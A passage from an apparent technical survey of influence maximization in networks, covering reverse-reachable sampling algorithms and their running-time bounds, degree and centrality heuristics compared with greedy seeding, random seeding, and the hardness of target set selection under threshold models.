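Together, A and B hit 8 of the 9 sets, which matches their spread of 8. C alone hits 5, so step 5 takes C first and ends with 7, the same mistake as before. Reverse sampling speeds up the greedy algorithm but does not improve its choice of seeds.

Once the sample exists, no more cascades are necessary. Choosing the seeds is now the maximum coverage problem from the previous section, with RR sets as the items to cover, and the greedy guarantee applies to it. A single sample also serves for every seed set at once, whereas simulation starts afresh for each. If some nodes matter more than others, we pick the target with probability proportional to its importance, and the same proof gives the weighted spread. (Choosing blockers takes a different kind of sample, because an RR set lists who could activate a node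 without showing which removals would save it.)

The time needed to build one RR set depends on its size. The identity also gives the expected size, which is the sum of every node's chance of being in the set and equals the average spread of a single seed. In the table, the sizes add up to 19, and so do the spreads of the nine nodes. High edge probabilities therefore make each search take longer, but they also make influential nodes show up more often, so fewer searches are needed. Borgs and colleagues observed that these effects roughly cancel, and their algorithm keeps sampling until the searches have taken a fixed total number of steps.

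### The factor that went missing

At a 2014 conference, Borgs and colleagues claimed that their algorithm's running time was near-linear in the size of the network, whatever the number of seeds, but the proof had a gap. After corresponding with them, Tang and colleagues reported that the bound needed an extra factor of k, the number of seeds. The revised paper by Borgs and colleagues gives the bound as O((m + n) · k · log n / ε²), where ε is the loss in the guarantee due to sampling. Borgs and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best spread in much less than m + n steps, so their method is close to the fastest possible for a fixed number of seeds. Careful descriptions now include that condition. For example, *The Solution Distribution of Influence Maximization* (2020) calls the method near-linear "for fixed k".

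The extra factor comes from the number of possible seed sets. A network of a million nodes has more than 10^235 seed sets of size 50. The greedy algorithm picks a seed set because it looks good on the sample, so the sample must not greatly overestimate the spread of any seed set. The chance of a serious error therefore has to be tiny for each one. The number of RR sets needed for this grows with the logarithm of the number of seed sets, which is roughly k · log n.

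Zhang (2026), in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, works out a number that is always sufficient. To reach (1 − 1/e − ε) · OPT with a failure probability of about δ, it is enough to draw

N = 27 · n · (k · ln(en/k) + ln(4/δ)) / (ε² · OPT)

The formula gives the number of RR sets, where OPT is again the best spread. For a million nodes, 50 seeds, a best spread of 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the number is about 149 million. The constant 27 is larger than necessary, since it only has to make the proof work, but the formula shows well which factors increase the number of sets.

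The parameter ε is subtracted from the guarantee, so ε = 0.1 guarantees about 53% of the best spread and ε = 0.2 about 43%. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples. The failure probability δ has little effect on the number of samples because it appears only inside a logarithm. In this example, lowering δ from 1% to 0.01% adds less than 1% to the number of samples. It therefore makes sense to set δ very low and use the computing time to reduce ε. Both parameters cover only sampling error, not errors in the edge probabilities.

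### From a theorem to a billion edges

The formula contains OPT, which is unknown in advance. The k seeds are themselves active, so OPT is at least k, and we can always use k in its place. In the example, however, that would replace 10,000 with 50 and require 200 times as many samples. Much of the progress after 2014 consists of better ways to decide when the sample is large enough.

Borgs and colleagues had avoided the problem by stopping after a fixed amount of work, but this was slow in practice. This rule makes the RR sets depend on one another, much as tossing a fair coin until the first head gives a distorted record, with heads outnumbering tails half the time and tails outnumbering heads only a quarter of the time. The algorithm needs a very large sample of RR sets to make the distortion negligible.

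TIM, the algorithm of Tang and colleagues, first computes a lower bound on OPT and derives the number of RR sets from it. It then draws that many sets independently and runs the greedy algorithm on them. In their tests it was up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods that had a guarantee. On a network of 41.6 million nodes and 1.4 billion edges, it chose 50 seeds in under an hour on an ordinary machine.

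That run used ε = 0.2, so it guarantees only 43% of the best spread. The seeds may well do far better, but the running time doesn't show how long it would take to guarantee the full 63%. The developers also measured that time themselves. A fair comparison would give every method the same network, edge probabilities, number of seeds, ε and δ, and measure the spread of each method's seeds with the same fresh simulations. The edge probabilities matter as much as the number of edges because they determine the size of the RR sets and therefore how much memory they take.

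Three later algorithms attack different parts of the cost.

IMM, which Tang, Shi and Xiao introduced in *Influence Maximization in Near-Linear Time* (2015), keeps TIM's worst-case guarantee and estimates the sample size better. Its analysis uses martingales, a tool from probability theory for sequences in which earlier results may affect later steps, such as whether to stop. The samples therefore do not have to be fully independent.

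OPIM-C (2018) measures how good its current seeds are instead of relying on a worst-case sample size. The RR sets used to choose the seeds tend to overestimate their spread, so it estimates the spread on a separate batch. It also computes an upper limit on the best possible spread and stops when the estimate is close enough to that limit, which can happen early on an easy network. A planner using any other method can also check the final seeds on fresh RR sets, which takes little computation.

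HIST (Hit-and-Stop), introduced in 2020, reduces the work in each search. It first commits to a few influential seeds. A later backward search can stop when it reaches one of them, because the final seed set is then certain to hit that RR set. The searches that would have grown largest tend to stop early. The same researchers also reduced the number of coin flips. When a node has 1,000 incoming edges, each live with probability 0.1%, only about one is live on average. Instead of flipping a coin for each edge, the search can draw at random how many edges to skip before the next live one.

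All these methods need live-edge graphs, and some models of spread have none. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) covers models that can only be simulated forwards. Its algorithm still uses forward simulations but needs fewer rounds. It sets a minimum gain, discards every node below it, shuffles the rest, and adds as many of them at once as it can while the average gain per node stays above the minimum. Then it lowers the minimum slightly and repeats. The number of rounds grows with log² n / ε² instead of with the number of seeds, k, which helps when a planner wants thousands of seeds.

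### Two ways to remove the factor k

The factor of k is tolerable with 50 seeds, but with 1,000 seeds on a million nodes it multiplies the bound by 1,000, and the method is no longer near-linear in practice. In 2025 K. Lakshmanan removed the factor for budgets below 1/ε, or fewer than ten seeds at ε = 0.1. Two preprints from September 2026 remove it for every budget.

Seddighin (2026), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*, shows that drawing k times fewer samples can fail badly. His counterexample, scaled to 100 million nodes, has one directed ring of a million nodes, 10,000 smaller rings of 1,000 nodes each, and 89 million isolated nodes. All edges have probability 1, and the budget is 10,001 seeds. The best plan puts one seed in each ring and activates 11 million nodes.

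One in a hundred backward searches lands in the big ring, and each of those takes a million steps. If the total number of steps is limited to the size of the network, about 111 million, the algorithm can run roughly 11,000 searches. Only about 1,100 of them land in small rings, so it never finds most of the small rings. Even if it uses the search results optimally and places the leftover seeds at random, it activates only about a quarter as many nodes as the best plan would.

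Exploring the big ring repeatedly after one seed has covered it wastes time, so Seddighin's algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it chooses seeds until the next one would gain less than half as much as the phase's first seed. It then draws a new sample containing only RR sets that the current seeds do not hit. To limit the running time, it abandons any search that exceeds a certain length, and it tests different limits until it finds one that loses few useful sets. In the example, a limit slightly above 1,000 steps ensures that little time is wasted on the big ring.

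Zhang takes a shortcut similar to HIST's, but with stopping points chosen at random. Before sampling, the algorithm chooses about εk/3 of the k seeds at random, favouring nodes with many incoming edges because those take the longest to search through. Every search stops when it meets one of these seeds. They may be poor choices, but with k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 there are only 33, and using 3.3% of the seeds this way lowers the guarantee from 63.2% to 61.1% at worst, before sampling error. The average time per search is roughly inversely proportional to the number of seeds chosen this way. The required number of searches grows with k, so k cancels in the total time and a factor of 1/ε remains.

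That remaining factor is the price. Leaving out constants, the running times compare as follows:

TIM: (m + n) · (k · log n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Zhang: (m + n) · (log(en/k) + log(4/δ)/k) / ε³

The new bound is better when the seed budget k is well above 1/ε, but it can be worse when k and ε are both small. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm reserves no seeds until the budget reaches 30, and below that it amounts to ordinary reverse sampling.

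Seddighin's bound is less practical. It contains log n to the 14th power, and a final adjustment of ε raises the power further. For a million nodes, log₂ n is about 20, and 20^14 is more than 10^18, while the factor k that the algorithm removes is at most a million. The true running time may be far lower than the bound, but the proof doesn't show whether it is.

Zhang credits Seddighin, who circulated a draft in June, with the first algorithm of this kind. Zhang developed another through repeated exchanges with the language model GPT-6 Astra, which helped generate and refine ideas and proofs that Zhang then verified. Seddighin used language models only to polish his text, and writes that it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on his ideas.

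Neither preprint contains experiments. A planner with a few dozen seeds to place has little reason to switch from the older algorithms, and one with tens of thousands would have to implement the new algorithms and measure their running time before switching.

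## Ranking nodes by degree or centrality instead of optimizing

Choosing seeds with RR sets requires a map of the network and a probability for every edge. Many planners instead give each node a score and take the k nodes with the highest scores. Most of these scores use only the pattern of links, and some take seconds to compute, but none has the greedy algorithm's guarantee.

### What the scores measure

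A node's degree is its number of neighbours. It measures how many nodes a seed can try to activate directly, but not how far the cascade can spread from them. Distance centrality takes the whole network into account by ranking nodes by their average distance to all others, shortest first. However, it counts a five-edge path as only five times as long as a one-edge path. If each edge has a 10% chance of passing on activation, the one-edge path succeeds one time in ten and the five-edge path one time in 100,000.

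In 2010 Maksim Kitsak and his co-authors proposed ranking spreaders by core number. The k-core of a network (this k is not the seed budget) is what remains after repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than k neighbours, and a node's core number is the largest k for which it survives. Someone with 50 acquaintances who know nobody else has core number 1, while each member of a group of six who all know one another has core number at least 5. Ranking by core number therefore favours a node with fewer neighbours in a densely connected part of the network over a hub at its edge.

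PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, imagines a walker who follows random edges but sometimes, typically at 15% of steps, jumps to a random node instead. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. This score favors nodes that others point to, so a seeder has to reverse the edges first. The walker then moves from a node to one that could have activated it, much like the backward walk that produces an RR set under LT. On an acyclic network, reversed PageRank ranks nodes exactly by their spread as single seeds under LT if each edge's weight is 0.85 divided by the number of edges into its target.

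Flaviano Morone and Hernán Makse introduced a node score called collective influence in 2015. To compute it, take the degree minus one of every node exactly ℓ steps away, add these up, and multiply the sum by the node's own degree minus one. The user chooses ℓ. The method picks the node with the highest score, deletes it, and recalculates the scores. Morone and Makse designed it to find the nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. That goal is closer to blocking cascades than to choosing seeds, and a node that connects two halves of a network is not necessarily a good place to start a cascade.

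### Hubs with the same audience

Suppose hubs H1 and H2 each have edges to the same 20 people, while H3 has edges to 15 others. The budget is two seeds, and every edge has the same probability p under IC. A ranking by degree picks H1 and H2.

Whether that is a mistake depends on p. H1 and H2 activate 40p − 20p² people on average, because someone both would activate counts only once. H1 and H3 activate 35p. At p = 50%, H1 and H3 activate more people on average, 17.5 versus 15. At p = 10%, H1 and H2 do slightly better, with 3.8 versus 3.5. The two pairs tie at p = 25%. Overlap lowers the expected total by p² for each shared person, so it hardly matters when p is small.

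When edges have high activation probabilities, overlap between hubs' neighbors can make ranking by degree perform far below the optimum. Suppose 30 hubs all have edges to the same 100 people, and 30 smaller hubs each have edges to 99 people of their own. If every edge has probability 1, the 30 nodes with the highest degree activate 130 nodes in total, while the best 30 seeds activate 3,001. The ranking achieves about 4% of the optimum, whereas the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 63%.

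Core number and closeness (the inverse of average distance) share this weakness with degree. *Identifying vital nodes for influence maximization in attributed networks* describes a "rich-club effect" in both, in which top-ranked nodes tend to be close together. Kitsak and his co-authors had themselves found that the distance between spreaders becomes crucial when there are several.

Degree discount, which Wei Chen and two co-authors introduced in 2009, corrects for part of the overlap. It assumes IC on two-way edges with one small probability p. Suppose a candidate has d neighbours, t of which are already seeds. The candidate escapes activation by those seeds with probability (1 − p)^t. Only then does seeding it gain anything, namely the candidate itself and on average (d − t)p of its other neighbours. Counting no further than those neighbours, the gain is

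(1 − p)^t · (1 + (d − t)p) ≈ 1 + p · (d − 2t − (d − t)tp)

and the expression in the last bracket is the candidate's score. At p = 1%, a node with 40 neighbours, two of them seeds, scores 35.24, so it loses to a node with 36 neighbours and no seeds among them. A simpler rule called single discount subtracts only t and would still prefer the first node, by 38 to 36.

Both discounts apply only when a candidate is directly linked to a seed. H1 and H2 share all their neighbours but have no edge between them, so either rule still picks both at any p. In VoteRank, a later method, every node votes for its neighbours, the winner becomes a seed, and the winner's neighbours lose part of their voting power. After H1 wins, the neighbours it shares with H2 have less voting power, so H3 wins the second round. But VoteRank would also choose H3 at p = 10%, where H2 is better, because its penalty doesn't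 depend on the edge probabilities.

### When random seeds beat the rankings

Kempe and colleagues also compared degree and distance centrality with the greedy algorithm and random selection, choosing up to 30 seeds. Their network linked physicists who had written papers together, with about 53,000 such pairs.

In a network of physicists linked by joint papers, the greedy algorithm's seeds activated about 18% more nodes under LT than seeds chosen by degree and over 40% more than seeds chosen by distance centrality. Random seeds did badly. Many of the best-connected physicists belong to the same cluster, so choosing all of them wastes most of the seeds. Under IC with a 1% activation probability per joint paper, each seed activated only about three other nodes on average, and choosing seeds at random was much less of a disadvantage.

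With an activation probability of 10% per joint paper, random choice outperformed both rankings once there were more than 12 seeds. The first well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network. The rankings jumped to about 2,415 active nodes and stayed there as more seeds were added, while the greedy algorithm kept gaining slowly.

The jump occurs because, at 10%, enough edges are live in the live-edge graph to join a large share of the physicists into one connected piece that contains nearly all the hubs. The first hub therefore activates the others, and seeding them adds almost nothing. A random seed usually misses the large piece, but if that piece holds about 22% of the nodes, 12 random seeds have roughly a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The seeds that land elsewhere activate people whom the hubs don't reach.

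Because random seeds were scattered, they beat two rankings that ignore overlap in the seeds' influence. They did not beat the greedy algorithm. Kempe and colleagues did not test degree discount, which did not exist yet.

### The case for shortcuts

Rankings look much better in *Systematic comparison between methods for the detection of influential spreaders* (2019), which tested 16 of them on 100 real networks small enough to run the greedy algorithm for comparison. The cascades followed an epidemic model closely related to IC, and each method could seed 5% of the nodes. The best rankings achieved more than 90% of the greedy spread. Adaptive degree was among them. Like single discount, it deletes each chosen node and recounts the remaining nodes' links. Combining two or more scores closed another 2–5% of the gap to greedy.

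This is good evidence that a fast method that corrects for overlap often comes close, but weaker evidence that a plain ranking does so with a small budget. Five per cent of the physicists' network would be 537 seeds rather than 30, and the seeds count towards the spread whichever method picks them. If 5% of a network's nodes are seeds, and the greedy algorithm activates 20% of the network while a ranking activates 18%, the ranking achieves 90% of the greedy spread but only 87% of what the greedy algorithm adds beyond the seeds.

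Planners also rarely know the whole network. *Influence Prediction in Collaboration Networks* (2025) chose seeds using partial data on researchers in general relativity, then measured spread on the network as it later developed. VoteRank did best overall, and high-degree seeding was competitive, especially when activation needed reinforcement from several neighbours. Under simple contagion, cascades quickly saturated the network whichever method picked the seeds. Two other methods that worked well on random networks did poorly on this real one, so good results on artificial networks are weak evidence that a ranking will work on real ones.

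Using a centrality measure to choose seeds can matter more than which measure is used. *Survey-calibrated agent-based modeling of peer targeting for promoting physical activity among adolescents* found in simulations that seeding central students generally sped up the spread of physical activity compared with random seeding, while the differences between centrality measures were modest.

Heuristics also make good starting points for a search. *An Efficient Network-aware Direct Search Method for Influence Maximization* (2025) found that classic heuristics needed far less computation than its search methods but gave worse seeds. It started its searches from seeds chosen by the single discount heuristic.

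### Spending the money on more seeds

Every ranking needs some data about the network, and collecting it costs money that could pay for more seeds. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) shows that under IC on a broad range of random networks, either random seeding with a few extra seeds spreads further than optimal seeding, or even optimal seeding doesn't spread far. Stanford GSB's *Are Influencers Overrated?* gives an example in which seven random seeds reach roughly as many people as five optimal ones, so a map of the network is worth no more than the price of two seeds.

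The large connected piece again explains why. Suppose that after flipping the coin for every edge, one piece contains a share g of all nodes and every other piece is tiny. The spread then depends almost entirely on whether at least one seed is in the large piece. Each random seed misses it with probability 1 − g, so r random seeds all miss it with probability (1 − g)^r.

| Share of nodes in the large piece | Random seeds for a 90% chance of hitting it | Random seeds for a 99% chance |
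|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the network. If there is no large piece, every seed activates only a small group, even if we use a map of the network to choose the seeds.

When the large piece holds only 1% of the nodes, reaching it takes many random seeds, so a hub is valuable. If a hub has 500 neighbours, each edge has probability 10%, and each neighbour belongs to the large piece with probability 1%, the hub connects to that piece with a probability of about 39%. Matching that probability takes about 50 random seeds.

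The argument also depends on the network having a single large piece. In Seddighin's network of one big ring, 10,000 small rings and many isolated nodes, the best 10,001 seeds activate 11 million nodes. The same number of random seeds would activate about two million, because most would land on isolated nodes. Hitting nine in ten of the small rings would take about 230,000 random seeds, or 23 times the budget. This network is artificial, but a country of separate villages or a company whose offices have little contact with each other has a somewhat similar structure. If each seed requires a week of training or expensive equipment, even two extra seeds may be too many.

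A planner can also survey only part of the network. In *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues study how to choose k seeds after a limited number of queries about who is linked to whom, so a planner can compare the cost of another query with that of another seed. *Influence maximization under limited network information* proposes picking people at random and seeding their best-connected neighbours. This favours hubs without a full survey, because someone with 100 contacts has 100 chances to turn up as a neighbour, compared with two for someone with two contacts.

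The result about random seeds implies that where a large piece exists, keeping the network map secret gives a defender little protection. An attacker who picks a dozen nodes at random may do nearly as much damage as one who has the map. Accidental failures at random points are then almost as dangerous as a planned attack.

### Choosing a method

A planner with a usable map of the network can tell which case applies by simulating cascades from a few hundred random nodes. If all the cascades stay small and the edges are weak, as in the physicist network at 1% edge probability, most of the spread comes from the seeds and their immediate neighbours. Degree discount then achieves most of the spread that optimization would.

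If some cascades reach a fifth of the network and the rest die immediately, the first good seed produces most of the spread. One or two hubs are enough to start the large cascade, and the remaining seeds belong in parts of the network that it doesn't reach. Choosing seeds at random and adding ten or twenty extra is reasonable when seeds are cheap and the network's structure is unknown, but choosing a hub is much safer when the budget covers only one or two seeds.

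Optimization helps most between these extremes, when cascades travel several steps but different seeds still reach different people. This was the case for LT on the physicists' network, where optimizing produced an 18% larger spread. That gain is worth an hour of computing if the planner already has a map of the network and trusts the edge weights.

Plain rankings work worse in clustered networks, because the top nodes are concentrated in one or two groups and their influence overlaps. If optimizing is impractical, the planner can divide the network into regions and choose high-degree nodes within each. *Contagion-preserving compression for multiscale epidemic modeling* found that a method of this kind consistently beat adaptive centrality rankings on several real networks. Overlap also reduces spread more when the budget is larger, at least until the seeds themselves make up much of the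 spread.

A planner who has edge probabilities can measure the spread from seeds chosen by ranking. The upper limit on the best possible spread, based on the k largest remaining gains, holds for any seed set, not just a greedy one. If that limit is only 5% above the spread the ranking achieved, further optimization isn't worthwhile.

All of this assumes that one active neighbour can be enough to activate a node. When nodes need a larger share of their neighbours to be active, *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) finds that influence shifts from the core of the network towards its periphery, whereas most centrality rankings place core nodes highest.

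## Choosing seeds when nodes need several active neighbours

Suppose a network has two groups of four nodes, and every node is linked to the other three in its group but to none in the other group. A node activates once two of its neighbours are active, and the budget is two seeds. With one seed in each group, every other node has only one active neighbour, so only the two seeds end up active. With both seeds in one group, the other two nodes in that group each have two active neighbours, so all four end up active.

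Under IC, it is better to place one seed in each group. If every edge has probability 1/2, a single seed activates an average of 3.25 of the four nodes in its group, including itself. One seed in each group therefore activates 6.5 nodes on average, while two seeds in the same group activate about 3.69.

In the first version, each node has a fixed threshold, as in Granovetter's crowd, and needs a known number or share of active neighbours. Fixed thresholds can produce increasing returns. For example, the first seed in a group may add one active node and the second may add three, so the final count is not submodular. The count after a single round isn't submodular either, as *Past-aware game-theoretic centrality* (2025) points out.

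The greedy algorithm still solves this example, because once it has placed a seed in one group, a second seed there gains 3. But it evaluates only one additional seed at a time. Another network has a group of 100 fully linked nodes that each need two active neighbours, and several separate pairs of nodes in which either node activates the other. A seed in a pair gains 2 and a seed in the large group gains 1, so with a budget of two, the greedy algorithm puts one seed in each of two pairs and activates 4 nodes. Two seeds in the large group would activate all 100. If that group had a million nodes, the greedy algorithm would still activate 4, so it can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best spread.

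Many of the methods built around the greedy algorithm also fail. CELF assumes that a node's earlier gain is an upper bound on its current one, which is no longer true. The sum of the k largest gains, normally an upper bound on the best possible spread, can now fall below it. At the start, the two largest gains are both 2, which would imply that no pair activates more than 4 nodes. A defender who relied on that bound would underestimate the worst attack by a factor of 25. RR sets cannot be used either, because they require live-edge graphs, and any process that has live-edge graphs is submodular.

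### The smallest set that activates everyone

A seed set that eventually activates every node is called a target set. Much of the theory of fixed thresholds concerns finding a smallest target set, which is known as the target set selection problem. In the usual version, links run both ways and each node's threshold is a whole number between 1 and its number of neighbours.

Ma (2020), in *Influence Maximization Under Generic Threshold-based Non-submodular Model*, gives an example with 19 nodes that all have threshold 2. One seed activates only itself, the best two activate 5 nodes, and five are enough for all 19. One of those five has to be a seed in any target set, because it can't reach its threshold even when everyone else is active. (Ma's model allows thresholds that high.)

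If every threshold is 1, one seed in each connected component is enough. If every node needs all its neighbours to be active, a target set is the same as a vertex cover, because two linked nodes that are both unseeded can never become active. In that case, a fast algorithm can find a target set at most twice the minimum size.

*Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations* (Feige and Kogan, 2019) notes that on networks where nobody has more than three neighbours, fast exact algorithms exist if all thresholds are 1 or all are 2. But if the same network contains both thresholds, finding even a rough approximation is intractable.

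The first strong result of this kind came from Ning Chen in 2009. For networks with n nodes, thresholds of 1 or 2, and at most some constant number of neighbours per node, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a target set within a factor of

2^(log^(1−ε) n)

of the minimum size, for any fixed ε > 0. This assumes that some problems in NP have no algorithm running in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time n raised to a power of log n. Feige and Kogan proved the same limit under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, and for networks where every node has exactly three neighbours. Leaving out constants, the factor is about 28,000 for a million nodes at ε = 0.1.

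The best known algorithm guarantees only a factor of about n/log n. One way to achieve this is to divide a million nodes into 20 blocks of 50,000 and test all of the roughly one million combinations of blocks. If the smallest target set has three nodes, the blocks that contain them also form a target set, so the search finds one with at most 150,000 nodes. Nobody knows whether a factor of n^δ is possible for some δ below 1. If a conjecture about how hard it is to find a dense cluster hidden in a random network is true, a factor clearly better than √n is impossible.

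Target sets are probably hard to find even when they are small. Testing every set of s nodes takes about n^s steps, so the exponent grows with s. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in f(s) · n^c steps, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but c is the same for every s. FPT is the class of these problems. *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations* (Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, 2014) shows that no algorithm with such a running time can keep its target set within any factor that depends only on s, unless FPT equals a class called W[P], which few researchers expect. The result holds even if all thresholds are at most 2, and also if every node needs half of its neighbours.

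### Building a circuit out of thresholds

The proof by Bazgan and colleagues starts from a circuit of AND and OR gates, with no NOT gates, and represents it as a network. A node that needs all of its incoming neighbours to be active acts as an AND gate, and a node that needs only one acts as an OR gate. The circuit problem is to switch on as few inputs as possible so that the output comes on. Dániel Marx had already shown that this problem is hard to approximate in the same sense.

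Signals in a circuit travel one way, but links in target set selection carry activation both ways. To let activation pass from u to v but not back, Chen placed four extra nodes between them, a, b, c and d, linked in a ring in that order, with u linked to a and c linked to v. Node c has threshold 2 and the other three have threshold 1. If u activates, it activates a, which activates b and d, and together these activate c. If v activates first, c has only one active neighbour, which is not enough to activate it.

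For a circuit with m inputs, the construction then takes four steps.

1. Make m + 1 copies of the circuit that all share the same input nodes.
2. Give each gate's node its AND or OR threshold.
3. Connect the output of every copy back to every input through a valve.
4. Give each input the threshold m + 1, so that an unseeded input activates only when all m + 1 outputs are active.

If some set of inputs turns the circuit on, seeding those inputs activates every output, the outputs activate the remaining inputs, and then all the remaining nodes activate. Conversely, if a target set has fewer than m nodes, at least one copy has no seed among its own nodes. No unseeded input can activate before that copy's output does, so the seeded inputs must turn the circuit on by themselves. Small target sets and small solutions to the circuit therefore correspond one to one, and an approximation for one would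 give an approximation for the other.

IC has nothing like an AND gate, because its activation attempts are independent.

### Networks where small target sets are easy to find

On a tree, one pass from the leaves to the root finds a smallest target set. At each node, the algorithm counts the children that are already active without that node's help. If the count meets the node's threshold, the node activates. If the count is one short, the node is not seeded, because it will activate once its parent does. If the count is two or more short, the node becomes a seed, because an active parent would not be enough. The root has no parent, so it becomes a seed if its count is short at all. *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds* (2026) studies the size of these sets when every node needs the same share of its neighbours to be active.

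The idea extends to networks that are nearly trees. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, and for any fixed treewidth there is a polynomial-time algorithm. But the exponent in the running time grows with the treewidth, and this is almost certainly unavoidable.

*The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs* (Ren and Bodlaender, July 2026) gives an exception for networks that can be drawn with all nodes on a circle and all links as straight lines, so that each link crosses at most k others (this k is not the seed budget). Given such a drawing, target set selection is fixed-parameter tractable in k. The algorithm divides the circle into triangles whose sides each cross at most k links, solves small pieces, and merges them. Because few links cross each side, it needs to store little information about the rest of the network.

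Social networks are unlikely to qualify, because two people who share many contacts already force many crossings, wherever they are placed on the circle. Deciding whether a suitable drawing exists is also hard.

Cascades are also easier to analyze when every node needs more than half of its neighbours to be active. If no node has more than Δ neighbours, s seeds can activate at most Δ · s further nodes. The proof counts the links between active and inactive nodes. This count starts at no more than Δ · s. Each time a node activates, more than half of its links leave the count and fewer than half join it, so the count falls by at least one. It can't fall below zero, which gives the bound.

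If each node needs more than half of its neighbours to be active and no node has more than 20 neighbours, ten seeds activate at most 210 nodes, and a target set must contain at least 1 in 21 nodes. A defender can rely on this limit without assuming anything about computational hardness. The limit can fail if exactly half is enough. In a ring where each node needs one of its two neighbours to be active, a single seed activates every node.

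For networks with none of these structures, planners fall back on search. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) describes a random search that moves among seed sets that already work, favours smaller ones, and keeps the best it has found. With suitable settings, the search eventually concentrates on the smallest sets, but planners still don't know how long to run it.

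### Lowering thresholds at a price

Seeding activates a node outright, but a discount or a training course may only make someone easier to persuade. In *Intervention Problems in the Linear Threshold Model*, Como, Durand and Fagnani (2026) study how a planner can activate every node at the lowest total cost by lowering nodes' thresholds. If lowering a node's threshold costs the same however large the reduction, the problem is target set selection. If the cost is proportional to the reduction, it becomes worthwhile to lower some thresholds only partway.

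In a group of four linked nodes with threshold 2, seeding two nodes outright is equivalent to lowering each one's threshold by 2, for a total reduction of 4. A total reduction of 3 is enough to activate both, because once the first node is active, the second has one active neighbour and needs its threshold lowered by only 1.

Como and colleagues show that the problem can always be treated as choosing the order in which nodes activate. Each node gets support from the neighbours that activate before it, the planner pays for any shortfall, and the aim is to find the cheapest order. There are too many orders to try them all, and finding the best one is NP-complete. When every node needs half of its neighbours to be active, the minimum cost depends only on the smallest number of disjoint paths that can cover the network, provided the paths can be directed without forming a cycle.

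Finding the smallest target set is NP-hard when every node needs all of its neighbours to be active, but the problem becomes trivial if the planner can give nodes partial help at a cost proportional to the amount given. Each link supports whichever end activates later, and the planner has to pay one unit at the other end, so every activation order costs as many units as there are links.

### When local rules make the total submodular

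Few planners need to activate every node, so we now return to the fixed budget and consider which activation rules preserve the greedy algorithm's guarantee.

Kempe and colleagues posed the question in their general threshold model, which covers both IC and LT. In this model, a node v activates once a function f_v of its active neighbours reaches a uniform random threshold. The function can be any that takes values from 0 to 1, is 0 for the empty set, and never falls when a neighbour is added. If v needs two active neighbours, f_v is 0 for one and 1 for two or more.

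Mossel and Roch (2009), in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, proved Kempe and colleagues' conjecture that if every f_v is submodular, then so is σ. So if each additional active neighbour has less effect on a node than the one before, each additional seed has less effect on the network, and the greedy algorithm keeps its 63% guarantee. The result also holds when some nodes are worth more than others. The theorem covers the final number of active nodes but not the number after a fixed number of steps, which Spaeh and colleagues have to assume is submodular.

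Live-edge graphs can't prove this, because many of these rules have none. The proof uses an equivalent definition of submodularity, which requires for any two seed sets A and B that

σ(A) + σ(B) ≥ σ(A ∩ B) + σ(A ∪ B)

The proof compares four cascades, which start from seed set A, from seed set B, from the seeds the two sets share, and from all their seeds together. It is enough to arrange the random thresholds so that every node active in the cascade from all the seeds is also active in A's cascade or B's, and every node active in the cascade from the shared seeds is active in both A's and B's.

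Using the same thresholds in all four cascades fails in the earlier LT example, where v has threshold 0.8 and two neighbours, a and b, each of weight 1/2. If A contains only a and B only b, neither cascade activates v, but the combined one does. Giving v the threshold θ in A's cascade and 1 − θ in B's fixes this. Both thresholds are uniform, so neither cascade's average changes, and one of them is at most 1/2, so v activates in at least one cascade. The full proof adds the shared seeds first, then the rest of A, then the rest of B, and reverses the thresholds only in the last stage.

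### What happens without that property

Kempe and colleagues showed that if the local rules can be anything, it is NP-hard to guarantee a spread of even OPT / n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. Any single seed already achieves OPT/n, so the hardness result rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

A small addition to the earlier covering construction shows why. Suppose ten seeds must cover 100 items, and a million extra nodes activate only when all 100 items are active. If a full cover exists, the best seeds activate more than a million nodes. If even one item stays uncovered, the total is at most 109. An algorithm that guaranteed 1% of the best spread would therefore reveal whether a cover exists.

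That network is artificial, and Schoenebeck and Tao (2017), in *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, asked whether realistic restrictions would help. They first restricted the network to communities nested inside larger communities, like cities within provinces, where the strength of a tie depends only on the smallest community that contains both people. The limit of n^(1−ε) still holds under this restriction.

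Their reduction again starts from Vertex Cover. Each vertex becomes a community with two cliques. The budget allows one seed in the main clique of every community, plus a second seed in k of them. The communities with a second seed correspond to the vertices in the cover. The cascade must then pass through one level for each edge of the original network, and it passes a level only if the community of at least one endpoint of that edge has a second seed. A very large group of nodes lies after the last level, and a single uncovered edge stops the cascade before it reaches them.

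Schoenebeck and Tao then studied local rules that violate submodularity only at the second active neighbour. That neighbour adds more to the activation probability than the first, as some studies of real adoption have found, and each later one adds no more than the one before. Suppose one active neighbour activates a node with probability 0.30, two activate it with probability 0.60, and later neighbours add less and less. This rule is submodular, but it would not be if 0.60 were raised to 0.61. For every fixed rule that violates submodularity in this way, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^τ of the best spread, where τ is a positive constant that depends on the rule.

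So no fixed percentage can be guaranteed, but this may matter less in practice than it sounds. If τ were 0.01, the factor for a million nodes would be only about 1.15. The greedy algorithm may therefore still be useful when the data fit a submodular rule almost perfectly.

### Putting the seeds together

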